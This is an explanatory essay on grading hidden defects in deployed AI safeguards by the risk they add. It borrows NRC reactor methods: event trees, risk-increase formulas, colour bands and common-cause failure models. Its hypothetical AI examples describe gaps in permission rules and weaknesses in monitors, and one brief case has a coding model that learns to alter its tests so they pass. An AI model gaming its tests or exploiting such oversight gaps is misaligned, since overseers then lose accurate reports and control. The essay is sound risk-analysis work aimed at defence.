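# Grading hidden safety defects in deployed AI systems by the risk they add

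## What is a latent safety defect, and why grade it?

A latent safety defect is a flaw in the design, training or configuration of a system in use that stays hidden until a particular situation exposes it. It may be in a valve, a line of software or a machine-learned model, and it may have no effect for years. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects power reactors, grades such defects by how much each one raised the probability of an accident. AI systems now have safeguards too, such as permission rules, human approval steps and models that monitor other models, and those safeguards can have similar hidden flaws. It is much less clear that anyone can grade these flaws the same way, because the nuclear method depends on estimates of how often trouble starts and how often each safeguard fails.

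### A valve and a permission rule

On 23 October 2010, operators at Unit 1 of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama tried to start a cooling loop. The reactor was already shut down, but its core was still giving off heat that the loop was meant to remove. A valve in the loop did not open. According to the *Licensee Event Report* that the plant's owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), filed with the regulator, the control-room lights showed the valve open although no water flowed. The operators were doing routine work for a refuelling outage, according to NRC's *Browns Ferry Red Finding and Notice of Violation* (2011). But the same valve also had to let emergency cooling water into the reactor in certain accidents. WBBJ's *Nuclear Plant Safety Concern Upheld* reports that it had been stuck shut since some time after March 2009, and no accident in that time had required it to open.

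A hypothetical AI case follows the same pattern. A company runs an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by operating software tools. A permission rule lists the tools that the agent can use to delete data only with a person's approval. Engineers then add a new storage tool that can also delete files, but nobody adds it to the list. For months the agent uses the new tool only to read and copy. Every task succeeds, the logs look normal, and the rule still works for the older tools. But if the agent tried to delete files with the new tool, it would skip the approval step.

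A clean operating record is poor evidence against a latent defect. Favarò and Saleh (2014), in *Observability-in-Depth*, point out that such defects by definition do not visibly affect a system's output in normal conditions, so someone has to look for them directly. They add that layers of protection can make the defects harder to find. Their example is the Sago coal mine in West Virginia, where 12 miners died in January 2006. A seal separated an abandoned section from the working mine, but it also hid the methane that built up behind it.

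### Defect, mistake, active failure, hazard, accident

The word "latent" here owes much to the psychologist James Reason. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, Reason (1990) contrasted active failures, which are errors and violations with an immediate bad effect, with latent failures, which are decisions or actions whose damage may lie dormant for a long time. In *Human error*, Reason (2000) shifted the emphasis to latent conditions, including long-lasting weaknesses in a system's defences, which he traced to decisions by designers, builders, procedure writers and managers. The later usage is more convenient for grading because it separates a mistake from the state it leaves behind, and that state is the defect to be graded.

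At Browns Ferry, the mistake was what the NRC (2011) described in its final grading letter as a failure to establish adequate design control and to perform adequate maintenance on the valve. The defect was the valve that could not open. In the AI case, the mistake was an omission that took an afternoon, and the defect was the gap it left for months. The distinction matters because the same lapse in maintenance can cause a trivial defect or a grave one, and because a defect can exist without anyone being at fault. Reason wrote that the decisions that create these weaknesses may be mistaken "but they need not be".

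People usually notice an active failure first. In Reason's example, the operators at Chernobyl broke plant procedures and switched off one safety system after another. The nearest AI equivalent would be an agent deleting the wrong directory, because the effect is immediate and visible.

NRC's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* defines a hazard, by contrast, as anything with the potential to cause an undesired event or condition that leads to equipment damage. Earthquakes are a hazard to every plant, well built or not. For the agent, one hazard is hostile instructions that somebody has planted in a document it reads. An accident is the harm itself, such as damage to the reactor core or the loss of a customer's data, and neither example has led to one. Engineers call an event or defect a precursor if it brought a system measurably closer to an accident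 that did not happen.

### One initiating event, two safeguards, three outcomes

An initiating event starts a possible accident and requires safeguards to respond. Examples are a reactor losing outside electrical power and an AI agent attempting a destructive action. A safeguard is anything meant to stop the initiating event from causing harm, and a backup is a safeguard that acts when another has failed. Analysts show these in an event tree. As NRC's *Event tree* defines it, the diagram starts with the initiating event and branches at each system depending on whether that system succeeds or fails.

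The NRC's glossary illustrates an event tree with the example of a parachutist. The jump from the aeroplane is the initiating event, and the main and reserve parachutes are the two safeguards. If the main parachute opens, or if it fails and the reserve opens, the jumper lands safely. If both fail, the jumper dies.

The agent's tree has the same form. It starts when the agent tries to delete files that it should keep. The permission rule may hold the action for approval, and a person then refuses it. If the rule lets the action through, it may still be blocked by a monitor, which is a model or program that watches an AI system's inputs, reasoning or actions and raises an alarm or intervenes. If the monitor misses it too, the files are deleted. For the newly added tool, the defect means that the rule never holds the action, so only the monitor can prevent the deletion.

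Some invented figures show how a tree turns into a risk. Suppose a parachute club makes 1,000 jumps a year. The main parachute fails once in 1,000 openings, and the reserve fails once in every 100 occasions on which the main one has already failed. Each of these fractions is a failure on demand, the probability that a safeguard does not work when an initiating event calls on it. The club should then expect

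1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 0.01 deaths a year,

or one in a century. This is the baseline risk, the estimated frequency of the harm when the system is as its designers intended. Now suppose a packing error has left every reserve unable to open. The reserve's failure on demand rises from 1/100 to 1, the expected toll rises to one death a year, and the difference, 0.99 deaths a year, is the risk increase that the defect causes.

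The calculation mixes two kinds of quantity that the NRC glossary warns people against confusing. An initiating event has a frequency, so many per year, whereas a safeguard's failure on demand is a bare probability without a unit. Their product is again a frequency, and how much it matters depends on how long the defect was there. The exposure time is the period for which the defect was present while the system was in use. If the club finds the packing error after two months, the defect has added 0.99 × 2/12, or about 0.17 expected deaths. At Browns Ferry the period could have been as long as nineteen months, though nobody could read its start off an instrument. (The NRC's glossary keeps "exposure time" for the length of a person's exposure to radiation. Its NRC risk assessment handbook uses the phrase for defects, and counts the time that repair takes as well.)

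The nuclear glossary also separates a failure mode, which is the way a component fails to do its job, from the mechanism that causes it, such as an electrical short. This distinction is useful for AI too. A valve can fail to open, fail to close, or open when it should not, and each mode has its own probability. A valve stuck shut can still stay shut when it needs to, so the defect matters only for initiating events that require it to open. The missing entry in the permission rule also matters only in some cases, since it leaves the agent's older tools as safe as they were.

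### Where latent defects sit in an AI system

The permission rule is part of the software around the model, which is probably where most people would look first. That software includes the developer's instructions to the model, the code that connects the model to tools, the accounts and access rights it runs under, and the logging. Defects here resemble ordinary software faults. An engineer who suspects a defect in the permission rule can compare the rule with the list of tools and find the missing line.

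Other defects begin in training. A developer may reward a coding model whenever its program passes a set of tests, and the model may learn to alter the tests when the problem is hard. Or the examples of requests that the model should refuse may be almost all in English, so that it refuses unreliably in other languages. The deployed system includes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusted, but not the reward or the data set. A flaw in the data therefore does harm only through the weights, though correcting the data may still be the best repair.

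Safeguards can also be defective. A monitor may receive only the first part of a long record of the agent's actions, or its alarm threshold may be so high that it almost never fires. When there is nothing to flag, such a monitor looks much like a good one, because neither raises an alarm. Many monitors are also learned models, so their weights can have the same faults as those of the model they monitor.

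Defects in weights are harder to locate and describe than any of the others. The Browns Ferry valve had a part number and one way of failing, and a technician could take it apart. In a model, a behaviour such as refusing or deleting depends on a great many weights, and each of those weights also affects many other behaviours. In practice, a tester describes the defect from outside, by saying what the model does on roughly what kind of input. The tester can't say exactly which inputs trigger the defect, having tried only a few hundred out of an unlimited number.

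Reason's earlier paper distinguishes failure types from their tokens, and although he was writing about people, the distinction fits well here. Poor training in an organisation is a type, and the many unsafe acts it leads to are its tokens. He called efforts to prevent one particular act from recurring "tokenism" and thought them futile. Somebody testing a model sees only tokens, the particular prompts that go wrong, and has to guess at the type. Further training may fix those prompts and leave the rest of the class untouched, or it may disturb some behaviour that nobody was testing. A weakness of this kind is also awkward to enter in an event tree, because a learned safeguard's probability of failure on demand depends on which inputs arrive, whereas the stuck valve's was 1 in any accident.

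### Why anyone grades them

Most systems have too many defects for their owners to fix each one on the day they find it. Reason holds that all systems have a certain number of these flaws, and the essay *How Complex Systems Fail* describes changing mixtures of latent failures in complex systems. Records from nuclear power support this. For *Summary report of events related to design deficiency* (Stručić, 2017), analysts screened thousands of event reports from four databases and kept 774 for close study. The faults included valves jammed by dirt or corrosion, and the report advised plants to list the valves they seldom operate and check those in important systems. It also recommended that equipment labels match the drawings. A wrong label and a jammed emergency valve are both design deficiencies, but few owners would give them the same priority.

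Counting defects would miss this difference. Reason assumed in 1990 that the likelihood of an accident depends on the total number of latent failures in a system, though he conceded that his account was "far from being a workable theory". A grade gives each defect a weight. The NRC does this with a significance grade, which is one of four colours, from green for minor through white and yellow to red. A screening step usually comes first, a quick and deliberately cautious sort that sets the minor defects aside. Grading is also meant to spare owners work of little value. *Causes and Significance of Design-Based Issues at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Lloyd, Boardman and Pullani, 2000) reviewed reported design problems with the aim of making NRC oversight follow risk more closely and reducing unnecessary regulatory burden.

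Ranking latent defects by the harm they have done works badly, because a dangerous defect may not have hurt anyone yet. In the parachute club, with one death expected each year, the chance that nobody dies in the first two months is about 85 per cent. Most clubs that found the packing error at that point would have no deaths on record, but the error would be just as deadly. In the real case of Browns Ferry, the valve had hurt no one, and KUNC's *Regulators say problem at Ala. nuclear plant was of high safety significance* (2011) reports the NRC's view that the public had never been in danger. The NRC still graded the failure red, because in some accidents the plant would have needed that valve to cool the reactor.

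Waiting for events to reveal defects is a poor policy for the same reason, yet it is common. In the international database that Stručić examined, design defects were most often discovered through an event with actual consequences, and the share discovered this way was growing. In the American, French and German records, a much higher proportion were found through reviews and maintenance.

Stručić also gives the best argument against grading. He writes that each cause should be treated in proportion to its potential risk, but because that risk is sometimes hard to estimate, "we should treat them equally". This is sensible for investigators, who want to learn from every event. But an owner with forty open defects and enough staff to fix five has to choose which to fix first, and without grading might choose by age or ease of repair. A rough estimate of risk would probably give a better order,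 provided it isn't arbitrary. For AI systems, the main question is whether estimates can meet that condition.

Grading a known defect is a smaller task than assessing the risk of a whole system. A full probabilistic risk assessment of a reactor adds up the frequencies of all the accident sequences that end in core damage. A reasonably complete set of initiating events is crucial to such an assessment, according to the NRC's glossary, and nobody has one for a general-purpose AI agent. To grade one defect, an analyst needs to know only which initiating events require the weakened part to work and which safeguards remain. The NRC (2021) rates the risk of a particular shortcoming in an owner's performance and leaves the plant as a whole to other assessments.

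Subtracting the baseline risk also cancels any error in parts of the estimate that the defect does not affect, because the same error appears in both cases. An error in the frequency of the relevant initiating event remains. If the club makes twice as many jumps as the analyst assumed, the risk increase is twice the estimate. Reason thought it virtually impossible to foresee all the local triggers of an accident and hoped that safety specialists could assess latent failures directly. But a grader needs at least a rate for those triggers to calculate the added risk. An owner also cannot tell from one defect's low grade whether the baseline risk was acceptable or how many other defects remain undiscovered.

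## How is a defect's grade calculated?

An analyst grades a reactor defect with the same arithmetic as the parachute club's, but with more initiating events and more safeguards. The baseline risk is a sum over every initiating event that could lead to the harm:

baseline risk = sum of (frequency of the initiating event × failure on demand of each safeguard against it)

The analyst then raises the failures on demand that the defect affects, leaves the other numbers alone and works out the sum again. Subtracting the baseline gives the risk increase while the defect lasts. The figure that decides the grade is this increase averaged over a year:

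averaged increase = (risk with the defect − baseline risk) × fraction of the year for which the defect was present

Multiplying the safeguards' probabilities of failure on demand is valid if the safeguards fail independently, or if each probability already assumes that the earlier safeguards have failed, as the reserve parachute's did.

### A pump that would not keep running

Suppose a design flaw would make one of a reactor's emergency cooling pumps stop soon after starting. The pump is needed after two initiating events: a loss of outside power and a loss of feedwater, the water that normally carries heat away from the reactor. The invented figures below give the risk in core damage accidents per million years.

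| Initiating event | Frequency per year | Failure on demand of the other safeguards | Risk if the pump fails 1 time in 100 | Risk if the pump always fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of outside power | 0.03 | 1/1,000 | 0.3 | 30 |
| Loss of feedwater | 0.1 | 1/10,000 | 0.1 | 10 |
| All events that do not need the pump | – | – | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Total | | | 1.0 | 40.6 |

The flaw adds 39.6 accidents per million years while it lasts. If the plant ran with it for 91 days, the increase averaged over a year is 39.6 × 91/365, or about 9.9 accidents per million years.

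The pump's probability of failure on demand rose to 1 because the flaw would have stopped it every time. Many latent defects do harm only in some cases, and the calculation must then include the probability that the triggering circumstance arises. NRC's *Significance Determination of Reactor Inspection Findings for At-Power Situations* (2000) describes emergency pumps that would wreck themselves if operators made an error while switching them to another source of water. The accident then requires a coolant leak, the operators' error and the failure of the alternative pumps, so the analyst multiplies the likelihoods of all three. If the invented pump's flaw appeared in only one start out of 20, its probability of failure on demand would rise from 1 in 100 to about 6 in 100, and the averaged increase would be about 0.5 in a million instead of 9.9 in a million. For the AI agent with the incomplete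 permission rule, the probability of the triggering circumstance would be the share of attempted deletions that go through the new storage tool.

For a reactor, the harm in these sums is usually damage to the core, so the NRC calls the baseline risk the baseline core damage frequency. NRC's *Technical Basis for Significance Determination Process* (2021) reaches the averaged increase by a slightly different route. It first works out a new annual frequency as a weighted average of the frequencies with and without the defect, and then subtracts the baseline. If *d* is the frequency with the defect, *b* the baseline and *t* the fraction of the year with the defect present, this is

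*d* × *t* + *b* × (1 − *t*) − *b* = (*d* − *b*) × *t*,

which is the formula above. (The 2021 text prints the same fraction in both terms of the average. This is presumably a slip, since the two fractions have to add up to one, as they do in the NRC's version of 2000.)

A yearly figure may look odd for a fault that lasted three months, especially since the owner has usually repaired a defect before anyone grades it. The NRC staff reasoned in 2000 that such a fault reveals an underlying weakness in how the owner runs the plant, which would produce similar faults at the same rate if nobody corrected it. That is a large assumption to make about a single fault, but the number can be read more simply without it, as the amount of probability the fault added while it lasted.

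### A condition and an event

The NRC calls a case like the defective pump a degraded condition, meaning that equipment was out of action for a time but no initiating event occurred. For a degraded condition, analysts calculate the increase in core damage probability, which is the extra chance of core damage over the exposure time. When the numbers are small, multiplying a frequency by a period gives very nearly the probability over that period. An extra 39.6 accidents per million years, over a quarter of a year, comes to about 9.9 chances in a million, the same figure as before.

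Now suppose that the plant loses outside power on the fiftieth day. The frequency of such losses no longer matters, because one has happened. The analyst calculates the conditional core damage probability, which is the chance that this event would damage the core, given what was working. The pump is certain to fail and the other safeguards fail once in 1,000 times, so the probability is 1 in 1,000. That is about a hundred times the figure for the condition, though the flaw in the pump is the same.

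The conditional probability measures how close the plant came to an accident on a particular bad day, so it depends on luck. The increase measures how much danger the flaw added over the whole time it was there, including the many days on which nothing happened. Somebody deciding whether to send inspectors after a scare needs the conditional probability. The increase is better for comparing flaws, because two identical flaws in identical plants get the same result whether or not a storm brought down a power line.

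The NRC chose the increase for its grades on similar grounds. Under the conditional measure, an owner would get a worse grade for the same fault if a second pump was out for routine maintenance at the time. The staff thought that unfair, since maintenance is good practice and the baseline already includes the time it takes. An analyst would also have to reconstruct every maintenance outage over the months the defect lasted. The NRC's 2021 rules contain one exception. If an owner's failing causes the initiating event itself, the analyst sets that event's frequency to 1 and all others to zero, calculates the conditional probability, and subtracts the baseline probability.

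A condition can be as serious as an event. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) lists the worst cases since the agency began looking systematically for near misses. One is an event at Catawba 2 in 1996, when the plant lost outside power while an emergency diesel generator was out for maintenance. The event's conditional probability was 2 in 1,000. Another is a condition reported at Shearon Harris in 1991, in which failed valves and drain lines would have diverted much of the emergency cooling water away from the reactor. The fault lasted a whole refuelling cycle, and analysts put it at 6 in 1,000, three times the figure for the power loss.

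### The four colours

NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026), manual chapter 0609, gives the bands that turn an increase in risk into a colour. The chapter took effect on 18 May 2026. It has a second scale for large early releases, accidents in which much radioactive material escapes before people nearby can evacuate.

| Grade | Increase in core damage frequency, per year | Increase in large early release frequency, per year |
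|---|---|---|
| Green | up to 1 in 1,000,000 | up to 1 in 10,000,000 |
| White | above green, up to 1 in 100,000 | above green, up to 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Yellow | above white, up to 1 in 10,000 | above white, up to 1 in 100,000 |
| Red | above 1 in 10,000 | above 1 in 100,000 |

Each limit is ten times the one before, so two defects of the same colour may differ almost tenfold in risk, and two reds may differ by more. The NRC counts the width of the bands as an advantage because analysts can vary their assumptions without changing the colour. This is true of a defect in the middle of a band, but the pump, at 9.9 in a million, is white and just below the limit for yellow. It would be yellow if the plant had found the flaw two days later.

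Red has no upper limit. According to the NRC, a red finding may involve an unacceptable loss of safety margin even though enough margin may remain to protect the public, as the agency judged to be the case at Browns Ferry. The NRC also combines the colours with its performance indicators, which are running measures such as how often safety equipment is unavailable, and increases its oversight of a plant as the results worsen. It set the limits for indicators and defects on the same scale so that it could count them together.

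A deficiency less serious than green is called "minor" and has no colour. It is not a finding, and inspectors do not evaluate it further. The 2026 revision changed the boundary between minor and green and moved the criteria into chapter 0609, to leave less to inspectors' judgement. It did not change how the NRC evaluates anything that may be worse than green. NRC's *Inspection Manual Change Notice ADVANCE SDP* (2026) lists 25 documents that the agency reissued together on 30 April.

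Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a law firm's summary for plant owners, traces the change to a 2024 act of Congress, a 2025 executive order, and the aim of spending less effort on low-risk matters. The new criteria include numerical thresholds and yes-or-no questions. If the staff disagree about how to screen a deficiency, a review board must meet, and a headquarters director must approve any departure from the guidance. Fewer small defects will probably appear in the public record as findings, which is a saving for owners but makes it harder for others to learn from small defects how often large ones arise.

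### Which defects get a colour

A fault that greatly raises the risk can still receive no colour, because the NRC assigns colours only to degraded conditions that it can trace to a performance deficiency. According to Morgan Lewis, a performance deficiency exists when the owner failed to meet a requirement or standard and could reasonably have foreseen and corrected the cause. The NRC chapter separates the deficiency from the condition it causes. At Browns Ferry, the deficiency was poor maintenance and the condition was the stuck valve.

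The NRC treats a random failure that no reasonable owner would have prevented as part of the baseline risk of running a large industrial plant. The NRC rules of 2021 describe a plant with three faults at once, one from a deficiency, one random and one from planned maintenance. Together they might be very serious, but the NRC bases the colour only on the fault from the deficiency and assumes the other two pieces of equipment have their normal reliability. It also grades two unrelated deficiencies separately, even if they overlapped, on the view that its later assessment of the whole plant will add them up. This makes sense for judging owners but works less well as a measure of how much danger a plant was in.

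The Accident Sequence Precursor program fills much of this gap. The NRC set it up after a review group in 1978 and the Three Mile Island inquiry both called for systematic study of operating experience. Its analysts don't have to find anyone to blame, and they assess simultaneous faults together. In one NRC example, a diesel generator fails its monthly test, and engineers find that it would not have worked at any time since the previous test. The other generator was out for planned maintenance for five days of that month. A precursor analyst calculates the risk from having both generators unavailable for those five days.

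The program defines a precursor as a condition that raises the probability of core damage by at least 1 in a million. An increase of at least 1 in 10,000 makes it an important precursor, and at least 1 in 1,000 a significant one. For events, the same thresholds apply to the probability of core damage given the event. However, the minimum for an event to count as a precursor is higher at plants where an unrecoverable loss of feedwater, or of the condenser that cools the used steam, would by itself put that probability above 1 in a million. This keeps routine shutdowns out of the count. If an initiating event and a degraded condition coincide, analysts calculate both measures and keep the higher.

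The two programs share data and computer models. Since 2006, analysts have used a colour grade instead of a separate precursor analysis when the grade covers the whole situation. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* matches the colours to the same powers of ten as chapter 0609, except that it puts a result of exactly 1 in a million in white rather than green.

The precursor program's scope seems better suited to AI systems. If a coding model learned to alter its tests, its developer may have broken no standard, because none covered the case. Under the rules for colours, the defect would then count as baseline risk.

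### Letters, credits and a matrix

Inspectors in the field do not have time to do a full risk calculation for every fault, so the NRC gave them a way to estimate the result on paper. The tables below follow the December 2000 version, which had three phases and left the first two mainly to inspectors. Phase 1 used a list of yes-or-no questions to screen out findings of plainly low risk. In phase 2, an inspector used tables to assess the remaining findings. In phase 3, a risk analyst confirmed or redid the result if it was worse than green, close to the edge of green, or in dispute. The NRC has since retired the tables, but they are the clearest guide to how the grading works.

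The inspector started with a notebook for the plant, which listed the initiating events that required each piece of equipment. They then gave each relevant event a letter based on how often it happened and how long the defect had been present.

| How often the event happens | Example | Defect present over 30 days | 3 to 30 days | Under 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than once in 10 years | Loss of feedwater | A | B | C |
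| Once in 10 to 100 years | Loss of outside power | B | C | D |
| Once in 100 to 1,000 years | Burst steam generator tube | C | D | E |
| Once in 1,000 to 10,000 years | Medium-sized break in the cooling system | D | E | F |
| Once in 10,000 to 100,000 years | Large break in the cooling system | E | F | G |
| Less than once in 100,000 years | Burst reactor vessel | F | G | H |

Each safeguard that still worked then received a mitigation credit, a whole number that represents its chance of failing when needed. A train is a set of pumps, valves and breakers that can perform a safety function on its own. One train received a credit of 2, which represents a chance of failure of about 1 in 100. A system of several identical trains received 3 however many trains it had, because a single cause may disable them all. A train with a steam-driven pump received only 1. An operator's recovery of the failed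 equipment also received 1, provided that there was time, people could reach the equipment, training and written procedures covered the job, and any tools were ready. Other operator actions received between 1 and 4, depending on how often people make mistakes when performing them.

If any one of several safeguards could prevent the damage, the inspector added their credits. If a function needed several things to work together, it received the lowest of their credits. In the NRC example, one cooling function requires two sets of pumps, each worth 3, and an operator's action worth 2, so the function is worth 2. An AI monitor that only alerts a person would likewise receive the lower of the monitor's and the person's credits, since a reliable monitor helps little if the person tends to miss the alert.

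The inspector used the letter and the total credit to read the colour from a matrix. The table below sorts the same results by colour. Its entries are total credits, from 0 to 6, and a dash means that no total credit gives that colour for that letter.

| Letter | Credit for green | Credit for white | Credit for yellow | Credit for red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 or less |
| B | 5 or more | 4 | 3 | 2 or less |
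| C | 4 or more | 3 | 2 | 1 or less |
| D | 3 or more | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 2 or more | 1 | 0 | – |
| F | 1 or more | 0 | – | – |
| G, H | any | – | – | – |

This is the multiplication from the start of the calculation, done by adding exponents. A credit of 2 stands for 1/10² and a credit of 3 for 1/10³, so two safeguards with these credits fail together once in 10⁵ times, which is a credit of 5. Each letter stands for a tenth of the frequency of the one before. If A counts as 0, B as 1, C as 2 and so on, the inspector can add the letter's number to the credit instead of using the matrix. In every row of the table, a total of 6 or more is green, 5 is white, 4 is yellow, and 3 or less is red.

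### Loss of outside power, with the defect present for over 30 days

A loss of outside power happens once every 10 to 100 years at a typical plant, so a defect that lasted more than 30 days gets the letter B. The colour then depends on what still works despite the defect.

- With one system of several identical trains and one separate train of a different design, the credit is 3 + 2 = 5, and the finding is green.
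- Two diverse trains, different enough for the NRC to assume that no single cause would disable both, have a credit of 4. The finding is white.
- If only the system of identical trains remains, the credit is 3 and the finding is yellow.
- A single remaining train has a credit of 2, which makes the finding red.

Multiplication confirms the white result. A frequency between 1/100 and 1/10 per year, times a 1/10,000 probability of failure on demand, gives between 1/1,000,000 and 1/100,000 per year, which is exactly the white band.

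The tables overstate the risk in several places, on purpose or for convenience. They treat a defect present for more than 30 days as if it had been there all year. Suppose that outside power fails once in 30 years, the remaining credit is 4 and the defect lasted 40 days. The tables grade this defect white, but the full calculation gives 1/30 × 1/10,000 × 40/365, or about 0.4 in a million, which is green. The tables also do not subtract the baseline. This makes little difference when the lost safeguard was reliable. If it used to fail once in 100 times, the baseline is only 1 per cent of the risk with the defect.

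The invented pump from earlier is graded with the same caution. It gets the letter B and a remaining credit of 3 for the loss of outside power, and the letter A and a remaining credit of 4 for the loss of feedwater. Both combinations are yellow. Phase 3 would lower the grade to white, at 9.9 in a million.

The tables could also understate the risk, because the inspector took the colour from the worst single accident sequence (one initiating event followed by one particular set of failures) and did not add the sequences together. Several results just inside green could therefore add up to a white. The NRC told inspectors to count the green results that were a single credit or a single letter away from white, and to send the finding to phase 3 if there were three or more. The same rule applied at the edges of yellow and red. Three is a reasonable number, because a typical result near the edge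 of green is around 0.3 in a million, and three of those come to about 1 in a million, the limit for green. But two results just under the limit would also exceed it together, and the count would miss them.

The method did not cover equipment that had become less reliable without failing. The NRC guidance describes a train with two pumps, either of which could do the whole job. If one pump breaks, the train still works but has no spare. The inspector could grade the finding as if the whole train had failed. If the result was green, there was little point in going further. Any other colour meant the finding needed a phase 3 analysis. A learned monitor that catches fewer attacks than it should is a similar case, and anyone grading it would need the full formula, with two measured failure rates instead of a credit and a zero.

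Full analysis has difficulties too. The exposure time is often a guess. Under the 2000 guidance, inspectors were to use their best estimate or, if they had no evidence of when the fault began, half the time since the equipment was last known to work. If nobody had seen the Browns Ferry valve work since March 2009, that rule would give about nine and a half months instead of nineteen. The frequencies of initiating events were based on actual counts from a study of American plants between 1987 and 1995, but the NRC admitted that there was no agreed method for estimating the probability of human error.

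Caution is meant only for the early phases. The NRC's 2021 rules warn analysts against biasing a final result upward just because they are unsure, or using a pessimistic figure in one place to offset an optimistic one elsewhere. Either adjustment would make it hard for others to see which assumption decided the colour.

### A flaw that disables nothing

One question in phase 1 deals with design defects. In the 2000 version, a deficiency in design or qualification was immediately graded green if somebody had confirmed that it did not cause a loss of function. (Qualification is the proof that equipment can withstand the heat, steam or shaking of an accident.) If the safeguard is just as likely to work with the flaw as without it, its probability of failure on demand is unchanged, so the formula gives a risk increase of zero. For example, an undersized pipe that still carries enough water breaks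 the design rules but adds no risk.

"Function" here means what the risk assessment relies on the equipment to do, which may be less than the design requires. NRC's *The Significance Determination Process for Findings At-Power* (2020) grades a design deficiency green if the equipment remains operable or can still perform that function. For example, a core spray system, which sprays water onto the fuel, may be designed to deliver enough flow for the biggest pipe break. The risk assessment also relies on the system in smaller accidents, some of which it may be able to handle with less flow.

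In 2026 the NRC made the outcome even milder. According to Morgan Lewis, a deficiency is minor under the new criteria if the safeguard kept its function without repairs, temporary measures, revised procedures or a fresh analysis. If the owner had to rely on any of these to show that the safeguard kept its function, the finding is green. The distinction is sensible because an owner who needs a new calculation to show that a pump would have worked did not know that beforehand.

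The grade depends on correctly confirming whether a defect is harmless. If someone wrongly confirms that it is, the defect leaves the process at the first question, and nobody estimates a frequency or adds up a credit. For a pipe or a pump, an engineer can calculate the worst conditions it will meet and test it under them. The risk of a wrong confirmation is greater where the range of possible situations is hard to describe, as it is with the inputs to a language model.

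Under the NRC's 2020 rules, a train that has lost its function can also screen as green in phase 1 if it was out for no longer than the plant's licence allows for repairs. These time limits were not necessarily based on risk calculations, but the agency says that in its experience such short outages seldom matter.

### From paper tables to computer models

The notebooks had to fit each plant because plants differ in their pumps, power supplies and procedures. In late 2000 the NRC expected to issue about 20 notebooks a month until March 2001. By 2007 it had added tables where an inspector could look up the pre-solved result for a given piece of equipment.

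The notebooks and tables became less accurate as plant owners modified their equipment and revised their own risk models, according to the NRC's history of the change. To keep using them, the agency would have had to maintain them alongside the computer models it already kept for each site. In June 2012 it archived the paper versions and switched to those models, which run on a program called SAPHIRE. An AI developer who drew up similar tables would probably have the same problem sooner, because a new version of the model or a new tool can change the safeguards within weeks.

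The move also removed Phase 2, a simplified second screening that an inspector could do alone. Under the 2020 rules, a finding that fails the screening questions goes to a detailed evaluation, in which an inspector supplies the facts about the plant and a senior risk analyst normally does the calculation. The software has a simple module that computes the change in core damage frequency much as the notebooks did, but it covers only accidents that start inside the plant and leaves out fires, floods and earthquakes. If the internal result reaches 1 in 10 million, a tenth of the limit for green, the analyst should also estimate how much these external hazards add. Another analyst must review any result above green.

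An inspector using the paper tables could see which letter or credit had produced the colour. The NRC staff worried that people without training in risk analysis would accept a computer model's results without knowing what they were based on. Their rules therefore require analysts to explain the most influential assumptions behind each grade. If two models of the same plant disagree, analysts must find out why before choosing between the results.

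## What happens to the grade when backups can fail together?

The grading formula multiplies the safeguards' probabilities of failing on demand. This can understate the risk about tenfold if the safeguards are copies of one design, because whatever stops one copy may stop the other. Safeguards of different kinds can also share a weakness. Suppose the AI agent's monitor uses the permission rule's list of tools to decide which actions to examine. The engineers would then have disabled both the rule and the monitor for the new storage tool when they left it off that list.

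A common-cause failure is the failure of two or more safeguards from one shared cause. According to NRC's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018), it requires a cause, such as a lapse in maintenance, and a coupling factor, something that exposes several components to that cause. For two pumps, the coupling factor may be a shared design, manufacturer, repair crew or room. Analysts count the failures together if both fall within the time for which an accident would require the equipment, which may be 24 hours, even if they aren't simultaneous. The physical faults can also differ. Poor control of procedures could leave one valve with a wrongly set switch and an identical valve with badly fitted packing, and neither would open.

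Analysts can model some dependencies directly. If two pumps run on one power supply, the supply becomes a component with its own probability of failure. Under the NRC screening guidance of 2000, inspectors were to look for a single support system behind several safeguards, since its failure might matter more than theirs. The term "common-cause failure" covers the dependencies that nobody has modelled, which are mostly in design, maintenance and organisation. NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) already had an appendix on such failures.

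### Two copies, then three

The simplest model of common-cause failure needs only one extra number. The beta factor is the share of a safeguard's failures whose cause also disables its partner. Let *q* be the failure on demand of each of two identical safeguards and *β* the beta factor. Each safeguard fails from a shared cause with probability *βq*, and from a cause of its own with probability (1 − *β*)*q*. The pair fails if a shared cause occurs or if each safeguard happens to fail separately:

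pair's failure on demand = *βq* + ((1 − *β*)*q*)²

With *q* = 0.01 and *β* = 0.1, this gives

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 = 0.001081,

or about 1 in 925. Independent safeguards would fail together 1 time in 10,000. More than nine tenths of the pair's failures come from shared causes, so there is little point in protecting each copy better against its own separate faults.

Adding a third copy removes only about 7 per cent of the failures. If a shared cause can disable all three, they fail together with probability 0.001 + 0.009³, which is about 1 in 999. No number of further copies could bring the figure below 1 in 1,000.

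This slightly understates the value of a third copy, because some causes disable two safeguards out of three and leave the last one working. The NRC uses a more detailed version, the alpha-factor model, which has separate shares for failures of one component, two components, three and so on. For a pair, its formula is the same as the one above, with the share of double failures in place of *β*. For three copies, suppose that out of 100 failures, 90 involve one copy, seven involve two and three involve all three. The NRC's formulas then put the chance of all three failing at about 1 in 3,200. The third copy is still worth having, but failure of all three is about 300 times more likely than the 1 in a million that independence would give.

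A beta factor of 0.1 may also be too low for AI systems. Two diesel generators of the same design differ in wear, repairs and the dirt in their fuel, whereas two copies of a monitor with the same weights and instructions are identical. If both copies receive the same record of an agent's actions, they will probably make the same mistake, apart from any randomness in how the model produces its answer. Their beta factor would then be close to 1, and the pair would miss almost as many attacks as one monitor alone.

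### Credits for copies and for different designs

The formulas for two and three copies explain why the NRC screening tables gave a system of identical trains a credit of 3, however many it had, but gave two diverse trains the full 4. A credit of 3 means 1 failure in 1,000, close to the pair's 1 in 925.

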